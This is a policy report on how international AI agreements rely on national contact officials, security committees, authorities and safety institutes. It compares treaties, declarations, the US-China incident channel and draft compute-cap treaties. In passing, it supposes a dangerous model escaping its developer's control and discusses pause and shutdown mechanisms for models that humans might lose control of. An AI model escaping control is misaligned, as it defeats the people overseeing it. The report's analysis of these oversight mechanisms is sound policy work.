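# National AI security committees and AI safety institutes in international agreements: how to design them and judge them

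## Why international agreements on AI depend on national bodies

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a set of promises between governments about how they, and the companies under their laws, will build, test or restrain AI systems. Some agreements are binding treaties, and others are little more than a joint statement at the end of a summit. In both cases, officials in each country do the work of keeping the promises. A state that has bound itself to an agreement is a *Party*. Any official, committee, authority or institute that a state appoints to carry out an agreement at home is a *national body*.

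International agreements depend on national bodies even when a strong international organisation oversees them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, is among the strongest such organisations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish violations. It reports to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Each member state then has to put those sanctions into effect at home and report back.

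An AI agreement needs people in each country who can receive warnings and act on them, for example when another government learns that a dangerous model has escaped its developer's control. Each country also needs someone to collect information from companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sorts what governments ask of AI developers into four groups: notice before a very large training run, details of physical and computer security, reports on big data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Developers report all of this to a government with legal power over them, and only such a government can enforce the rules by fining the company or stopping the run. Ministers also need technical advice, because few of them can judge what a test result means.

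### The four kinds of national body

A *designated official* is a named person or office that other Parties can contact and that speaks for its government. Treaties often call this a "contact point" or "focal point". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came close to this role in November 2026, when he spoke publicly for Washington about a planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A single official can respond to an urgent warning faster than a committee, which has to assemble first, and can give other Parties a single answer. But an official working alone knows only what colleagues pass on, and usually cannot order a company to do anything.

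An *AI security committee* is a standing group of senior officials from several ministries and agencies that decides or advises on AI and national security. One example is the American "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, though it is doubtful whether it counts as "standing", since *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it has a 120-day window for its task. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, alongside officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the office that manages the federal workforce. People in such posts can settle questions that no single ministry can, such as whether the intelligence agencies will share a warning with a foreign government. But they still need others to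 supply the facts. At its first official meeting, the group agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026).

A *national authority* is an office with legal powers to collect declarations, inspect and enforce a treaty inside its own country. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every Party to designate one. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, gives an example of the daily work. Both countries authorised national bodies to carry out the agreement. According to Wasil and colleagues, the American body, the On-Site Inspection Agency, trained inspectors, organised inspections of Russian facilities and escorted Russian inspectors around American ones. An AI counterpart would deal mainly with private companies, so it would need a law that lets it demand records and enter buildings. The other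 kinds of body normally lack this power to compel.

An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed research body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safe. Some governments call theirs a security institute or a standards centre. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, which wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the growing risks (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by one of the MPs who questioned him, includes the passage he read. It says that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this speeds up development, and that how far the process will go is "highly uncertain". An institute with its own researchers can give a government such judgements without relying on the companies'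 word, but it usually cannot compel companies to cooperate. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes Burnham as asking companies to be transparent and "offering" them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation of their models.

One office can hold more than one of these roles. An institute's director might also be the country's contact point, and a national authority might employ its own testers. Problems arise when a government fills one role and assumes it has covered the rest. For example, a country with an excellent institute but no national authority may learn that a model is dangerous and have no legal way to stop it.

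### Treaties, declarations and announcements

How firmly an agreement can require any of this depends on its legal form.

A *binding treaty* creates duties under international law. A government usually signs it first and ratifies it later, often after a vote in parliament. The example in AI is the Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which was opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Each Party must "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give the convention effect, and have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance. A treaty can therefore require a state to have a body with particular qualities but let the state choose which office takes that role.

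The convention leaves similar room on private companies. Each Party must address the risks that companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists some of these declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without naming any. A foreign government could check the EU's promise against a published law, but would find Ukraine's much harder to check.

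A state that has signed the convention must also ratify it before it is bound to set anything up. In October 2026 the database listed twenty states and the European Union as signatories, but only the Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The database listed no date for the convention's entry into force. The United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2024 and had not ratified two years later.

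In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes a framework convention as a broad treaty, like the UN's on climate change, that sets out principles and institutions for later action to build on. Drafters can put the duty to appoint a national body in the framework itself, where it binds every Party from the start, or in a later, more detailed agreement that some Parties may never join.

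A *political declaration* is a public promise without legal force. Nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed one in Paris on 9 November 2026 with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to oversight by those authorities. This assumes that such authorities exist, but the declaration does not require a government to create one, so a signatory without one has broken no explicit promise. The signatories went no further than "exploring whether" a mechanism for cooperation over incidents would help.

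Governments sometimes use a non-binding text to ask for a binding one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Other countries cannot enforce such a call, but it adds political pressure. For example, a minister who wants money for a testing institute can point to the head of government's signature.

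A *summit announcement* is looser still: each government tells the public what its leaders agreed, and there may be no common text. After the US-Chinese summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House and China's State Council each described the planned incident channel in their own words and used different names for the accompanying dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). An announcement can lead a government to appoint someone within weeks, faster than any treaty, but the government can later let the post lapse without breaking a rule.

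### Why AI is harder to oversee from abroad than missiles

*Verification* is how one Party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Wasil and colleagues write that under START I, the two sides monitored each other mainly by satellite and agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring. They also allowed routine and short-notice inspections, and at certain facilities foreign inspectors were present around the clock to check every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. These items were large metal objects owned by the states that had signed the treaty.

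AI agreements mostly concern *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time. Belfield defines them more narrowly, as models that are trained with more computation than any before them and that may pose significant risks to national security. Since capability is hard to measure before a model exists, regulators have often used a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which rules apply. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold. The same paper puts GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times more. The threshold was therefore five times the computation used to train GPT-4.

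Compute thresholds are attractive because a company can calculate a model's training compute in advance, whereas it often learns what the model can do only after training or even after release. But better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a developer can reach the frontier while staying below the threshold, and a fixed number in a treaty goes out of date. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would undercut the case for compute-based rules. A national body therefore has to keep testing what models can do and tell the other Parties when the threshold no longer covers the right models.

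Private companies build frontier AI models, so a government that agrees to limit frontier training can keep its promise only if it can find out what a handful of companies are doing and has the legal power to stop them. By contrast, a president who agrees to cut missiles can order the armed forces to do it.

Belfield argues that AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear technology because frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible data centres, and because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This is right about the hardware, but while satellites can pick out a very large data centre, they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Belfield's remedies for this gap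 include usage reports, audits and coded challenges sent to random chips to see whether they are busy. These remedies begin with domestic regulators, and the proposed international agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems.

Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. The same model can find flaws in a bank's software and in an enemy's, and the military version doesn't need a separate factory. States are reluctant to accept outside control over military and security uses. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, does not require Parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. Much of what a security agreement would need to cover falls into these three areas, so someone inside the government with a security clearance has to check it.

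Secrecy is another reason to rely on national bodies. Test results can reveal how to misuse a model or expose a company's methods, and the Paris signatories agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for proprietary information. That convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to it until defectors exposed the work. A national body can partly solve this problem by reading the full results and passing on what other Parties need to know, though those Parties then have to trust its summary.

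### What decides whether a body is effective

That trust depends on three questions about the body: what it may do, who sits on it, and who can overrule or abolish it.

The American task force has a strong membership, since its leaders can speak for intelligence, defence and consumer protection, but its task gives foreign governments less reason to rely on it. In the announcement quoted in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026), Trump charged it with protecting Americans and with coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. A rival government might reasonably wonder whether such a group would report a violation by a leading American company. The task force also answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and because it was set up by announcement, a president can probably end it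 the same way.

Britain's institute has the technical staff. Its letter of 29 November reached the public quickly because Prime Minister Burnham wanted it public, and a letter he liked less might not have been published. Burnham also announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. That puts decisions at the top of government, but nobody on the committee can overrule him.

In 1998 the US government merged the On-Site Inspection Agency into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which went on to do similar work under a later treaty, New START. Abolishing an office matters less if its duties, staff and legal powers move elsewhere intact. Good design has limits, though. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and no inspection agency on either side could reverse that.

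Anyone drafting a treaty article on national bodies should start with what governments have already agreed to appoint and what the published draft treaties would add, because states sign more readily when a text builds on their earlier promises. The drafter can then settle the kind of body and its mandate, then its members, and then the protections that keep ministers and companies from dictating its findings. The body's access to models, its staff and money, and its links to foreign counterparts follow from the mandate. The last step is to write the article itself, along with a way to check that each Party has complied with it.

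## What governments have already agreed to appoint

Very few international texts on AI oblige a government to appoint anyone. One treaty does, but most of the others express support for safety institutes, call for oversight by unnamed senior officials, or leave open who will do the work. They are still useful to drafters because they show how far governments have been willing to go and supply wording that some governments have already accepted.

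### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 26 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires each Party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance with the convention. Because a Party may designate a mechanism, it can give the job to an existing office, such as a data protection regulator or an ombudsman.

An earlier text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was more specific. The chair of the negotiating committee prepared it in January 2023 as a starting point for the talks, and its Article 29 dealt with "national supervisory authorities".

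| | Draft Article 29 (January 2023) | Final Article 26 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Body | National supervisory authorities | One or more "effective mechanisms" |
| Main task | Supervise compliance with the rules on assessing AI risks and impacts | Oversee compliance with the convention's obligations, "as given effect by the Parties" |
| Independence | Independent and impartial in its duties | Carries out its duties independently and impartially |
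| Means | Sufficient resources and properly trained staff | Necessary powers, expertise and resources |
| If there are several | No provision | The Party helps them cooperate, where practicable |

The final text kept the requirement of independence almost unchanged but replaced "authority" with "mechanism". An authority is an office with a head and staff, while a mechanism might also be a parliamentary committee or an arrangement that splits the work among several regulators. That flexibility suits countries with different legal systems and probably made the text easier to sign. It also makes it harder for other Parties to find out who is accountable for compliance, since no article expressly requires a government to tell them which mechanism it has chosen.

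The body's task changed too. The Council of Europe draft required Parties to ensure that developers and users of AI systems acted against the risks they identified and kept records of the process. The supervisory authorities would have checked this, which would have involved examining companies' own risk management. The final mechanism covers more subjects, including equality, privacy and remedies. But it oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which seems to mean as each government has put them into its own law and practice. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures" for private companies, so its mechanism could have few company rules to oversee.

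The draft would also have required each Party to make it legally possible to impose a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI where the "competent domestic authority" thought this appropriate and necessary. Article 16 of the final text only requires a Party to "assess the need" for a moratorium, ban or other measure against uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that decides against a ban after this assessment does not have to create the power to impose one.

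Article 26 is stronger than the draft because it adds "powers". The draft mentioned money and trained staff, but a body can have plenty of both and still be unable to demand a document. The article does not list the powers, so a government could argue that a power to request information is enough. Another Party could reasonably reply that a mechanism companies may ignore is not "effective".

Other articles of the Council of Europe convention give national offices more work. Article 14 requires that people have an effective way to complain to "competent authorities" about violations of their human rights, and that authorised bodies receive information about AI systems that could significantly affect those rights. Article 13 calls on Parties to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. A single office could do all of this, but handling complaints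 alone would not satisfy Article 26, which also requires someone to monitor whether the government is complying with the convention.

### Defence, national security and research

Article 3 of the convention contains its exclusions for defence, national security and research. The national security exclusion is optional, so a government may include its intelligence agencies or leave them out without anyone's approval. The January 2023 draft had excluded only AI used for national defence, so negotiators added the wider security exclusion later.

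The exemption rests on "the understanding" that exempt activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. However, the treaty gives the independent mechanism no right to check whether they do.

If an intelligence agency uses a language model to screen private messages for foreign spies, its government can exempt that use from the convention. The convention does apply if a city's housing office uses the same model to rank applications. Commercial frontier models are harder to classify. A government might treat a company's model as a security matter because the model can find flaws in critical software. Article 3 doesn't say how close the link to security must be, so each Party decides for itself.

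The convention's exclusion for research on unreleased systems does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers often discover dangerous capabilities before release, so a national body that relied on the convention alone would often get involved late. However, the exclusion does not affect Article 25, which requires Parties to exchange information "as appropriate" about significant effects of AI, including risks "that have arisen in research contexts". One government could therefore use the convention to warn another about an unreleased model, as long as the danger concerned human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not require Parties to name a contact point, so the government would first have to find out whom to contact.

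### When the duty would begin

Only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe convention by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch treaty database. Twenty states had signed it. Fifteen of them are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed during 2026. No EU member state has signed separately, and China has not signed.

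The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories have to ratify. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. For example, if the fifth ratification had arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

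The duty to set up an oversight mechanism applies as soon as the convention takes effect for a Party, with no separate deadline. Within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, each government must report on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member governments, decides the format of these reports, so it could require every government to name its oversight mechanism and state that mechanism's legal powers and budget.

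A government that appointed nobody would face little formal pressure. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The 2023 draft also mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, for states that agreed to use them, but the final text does not. A federal state may also limit its commitment. It must apply the convention to its central government, but where its constituent states have jurisdiction and no constitutional duty to legislate, it need only inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act. This could matter a great deal if the United States ratifies, because its states pass many of its AI laws.

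### The EU's deadline for national authorities

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the firmest duty to appoint of any text discussed here. Although it is EU legislation rather than a treaty, it binds 27 countries, and the EU has declared that it will use the Act to apply the convention to companies.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one *notifying authority* and at least one *market surveillance authority*. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. Each country must also name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. The deadline for these appointments was 2 August 2025. Governments must also report to the European Commission every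 two years on the authorities' money and staff.

Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, but the fixed date made those failures visible, because anyone could ask the next day which countries had named theirs. When a government promises "effective mechanisms" without a date, nobody can tell when it has missed its commitment.

The Act is a less complete template for security. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also has the Commission, through its AI Office, supervise companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. A member state can therefore comply fully with Article 70 without having its own office that can examine a frontier model.

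### Senior officials for military AI

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) covers some of what the convention leaves out. The United States launched it in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. It has no legal force. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though China and Russia had not.

The endorsing states accept that they should ensure senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI with high-consequence applications, including weapon systems. This is the closest that any widely supported international text comes to requiring states to name people responsible for AI security, but it does not require them to do so. A state need not specify who the officials are, how senior they must be, or whether they can stop a deployment, nor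 tell other governments whom it has chosen. A defence ministry could reasonably claim that its existing chain of command meets the standard.

The phrase "high-consequence applications" is also open to interpretation. A system that selects targets surely counts. Software that predicts when a truck needs repair probably doesn't, but software that decides which units get spare parts in wartime might. A more precise commitment could require each state to keep a list of the applications it considers high-consequence and name an official responsible for each. The state could keep the list secret but tell other governments which office maintains it.

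Neither the convention nor the declaration clearly covers a civilian intelligence agency's use of AI, or a government's handling of a private company's model that has become dangerous. The convention's independent mechanism need not examine national security work, and the declaration's senior officials deal with the armed forces. An AI security committee would spend much of its time on these two kinds of case, but no international text yet requires a state to have such a committee.

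### Safety institutes after Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Their agenda included safety testing tools and "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research". The declaration did not call on anyone to found an institute, but Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the summit.

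The *Seoul Declaration* (2024) was more explicit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted it on 21 May at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. They supported participants' efforts to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". In an accompanying statement of intent, they pledged to promote cooperation between such institutions on safety science. China, which had joined the Bletchley text, did not sign.

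This language encourages governments that are already acting, but a signatory with no institute does not violate it. A signatory with a small research programme can claim to have done what the text describes. The phrase "and/or other relevant institutions" would cover both a university grant scheme and a laboratory with access to unreleased models.

Yet governments did build institutes in these years, and the summits helped them announce the work and find foreign partners for it. The weakness of the Seoul text was that it did not fix what an institute must do, so Britain and the United States could change their institutes' work without any other country's agreement when priorities changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. In June 2025 the United States turned its own institute into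 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis towards standards and competitiveness.

In 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It says governments should encourage public bodies and companies to consider adding an independent AI ethics officer, or another way to oversee ethical assessments and audits. Governments have no duty to appoint such an officer, who would work inside a single organisation and could not speak for the country.

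### The United States and China in 2026

The two countries with the most advanced AI developers spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI risks. Neither government's summit text on the talks names an official or body to run them.

China and the United States had little to build on. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, their previous formal talks on AI risk took place in May 2024, and they held no more for two years. Later in 2024, they did agree on the importance of keeping human control over nuclear weapons.

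After President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, describes the broader aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the AI talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest.

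China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Holding it within an existing negotiation on tariffs and trade had practical advantages, because the negotiators already knew each other and had a timetable. It also made the AI talks vulnerable to trade disputes, since a side that walked out over tariffs might walk out of the AI talks as well.

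The leaders made the arrangement more formal when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passage reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version, the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" throughout and schedules the next exchange "in November 2026".

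Without a joint text, the two governments have published different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence". China's official English text did not use the term. This difference is minor, but the governments could also disagree over what counts as an incident.

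Neither text answers the more practical questions, either. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) gave one reason in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?). People involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very short, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary's own list of those issues included which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

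Other points in the Xinhua list say more clearly who does the work, while the AI point mentions only "the two sides". The trade point refers to the two economic and trade teams and a Board of Trade. The drugs point attributes joint investigations to the two countries' counter-narcotics and law enforcement agencies. Another paragraph commits the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Negotiators may not have decided who would handle AI, or each government may have wanted to keep its choice open.

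Before the summits, some Chinese specialists had described what Beijing might accept. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics, including communication about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. These were personal views, not government policy, but they suggest that China would resist a duty to appoint a body on an American model. A reciprocal duty for each country to name one office and tell the other would be easier to accept.

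Bessent gave a fuller account of the American plans on 10 November, a week before travelling to China. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to prepared remarks quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders were to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

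It is unclear what the November exchange produced. On 20 November the White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), whose title and summary emphasize economic gains. Four days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri discussed what developers should have to do before they release a system. The caption to the article's photograph still described the next dialogue as planned for November. It would be unwise to assume that the channel is working, or that either country has appointed someone to answer it, until one of the governments publishes a name or an office. Web pages that describe a signed US-China AI treaty go far beyond anything in the September texts.

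### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

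It is a proposal, and other governments have yet to negotiate its text. Two of its themes would be hard to put into practice without national bodies. A promise to disclose incidents requires an office in each country to learn of them from companies and decide what to pass on, and independent checks have to be carried out by someone other than the developer. Britain could ask each G20 member to name an incident contact and a testing body by a fixed date.

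The G20 is a more promising place for such a request than the Council of Europe in one respect, since China is a member. But the United States and China would both have to agree, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The most likely early result is therefore a political text with modest duties. Governments might accept a duty to name one contact official, which costs little and does not restrain any company, even if they would reject a duty to create an inspectorate.

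### The duties compared

The table also includes the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

| Agreement | Legal force | Body required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding once in force and ratified; no entry-into-force date listed in October 2026 | One or more independent oversight mechanisms | When the convention takes effect for the Party; first report within two years |
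| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding on EU member states | A notifying authority, a market surveillance authority and a single point of contact | 2 August 2025 |
| Military AI declaration (2023) | Political | Senior officials to oversee high-consequence military AI | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Political | None; encourages public-sector capability | None |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Political | None; supports safety institutes and similar bodies | None |
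| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Summit announcements | None named | Next exchange due by or in November 2026; none for the channel |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Political | None; assumes that competent authorities exist | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Not yet negotiated | Britain aims for 2027 |

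## What draft AI treaties would require states to set up

Researchers and campaigners outside government have drafted AI treaties far stricter than any that governments have signed. Several would ban the largest training runs, and one would allow them only with the approval of an international project. The drafts describe new international bodies in detail, sometimes down to the voting rules, but include much less about the national officials who would have to find the chips and stop the runs.

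### Duties without an office

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on all AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, civilian or military. Developers working between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. The draft assigns many tasks to governments but doesn't specify which part of a government should carry them out.

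Article IV makes the heaviest demands on officials. Each state must write an emergency plan and test it regularly, to show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development. Miotti's examples include stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, and withdrawing access to a model that people are already using.

Officials might have very little time to stop a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. On the same assumptions, 16,000 chips would take less than eighteen hours. To pass Miotti's test, a country would need someone who learns about large runs before they start and can legally stop one overnight.

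A test like this has an advantage over a duty to appoint an office, because a government with an impressive committee but no legal powers would fail the test. But the draft does not entitle other Parties to watch the exercise or see the results, so they might not know if a government failed.

Article V requires states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". The draft does not create such an authority, and Article VI only commits governments to negotiate one in good faith. States also recognise the need for a procedure that would let independent evaluators investigate inside their borders, but they promise only to negotiate it.

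Article VIII adds an international hotline for "direct communication between leaders". It also requires each state to open a similar channel through which AI developers would have to report dangerous work. A president could not read technical reports from every developer in the country, so some office would have to sort them. Miotti leaves each government to decide which office.

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, would give much of the work to international bodies. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), it would establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop all models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and no one, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. National officials would not have to judge whether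 a company's model above the lower threshold was safe, because no company could lawfully build one, but somebody would still have to check whether companies were trying to.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that governments build the most advanced AI together, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and members would vote in proportion to their shares. Members would promise to train models above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP only with the project's approval, and to accept checks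 that those models were not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

The draft treaty does not identify who in a member state would look for unapproved runs. Outside the treaty text, Forethought also suggests giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also keep part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. They would work only if somebody in Ottawa or The Hague kept the switch and had clear authority to use it. The original Intelsat settled who would represent each member by requiring its government either to sign the operating agreement itself or to designate a telecommunications body to sign. The United States designated a company, Comsat.

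### Safety institutes that can trigger a pause

After reviewing others' proposals, Scholefield and colleagues wrote their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Their treaty, which is a list of provisions rather than a finished legal text, gives national bodies much more responsibility than Miotti or Forethought do.

In the treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose, AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. They could add other measures, because compute is an imperfect guide to risk. The treaty would ideally cover public and private developers, and civilian and military models. Unlike Bilge, Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international laboratory. They don't propose a figure for the threshold, but the proposals they reviewed range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

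The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have "grey or white box access", meaning they could examine some or all of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Institutes might also require a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that risks stay below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where the American regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year.

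If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The risk could come from misuse, malfunction or humans losing control of the system. The government has to act on the institute's technical finding, even if a minister disagrees with it or wants a national company to beat its rivals.

The paper's abstract goes further and proposes that the institutes themselves have "authority to pause development". A drafter has to choose between these versions. An institute that only makes findings can leave enforcement to another office, but one that gives orders to companies needs a law authorizing it to do so.

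The list of provisions also doesn't settle what happens when an institute can't tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the state's duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, so an undecided institute would not trigger a pause. This could happen often, since Britain's institute acknowledged in 2024, in a statement that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that its tests could not certify a system as safe. A drafter could fix this by forbidding further development until the institute approves it in writing, but a slow or understaffed institute could then hold up a company for months.

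It is also unclear which country's institute decides. The provisions describe an international network in which an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. In practice, the American institute might decide alone about American models. The provisions do not cover what happens if the British institute looks at the same evidence and disagrees.

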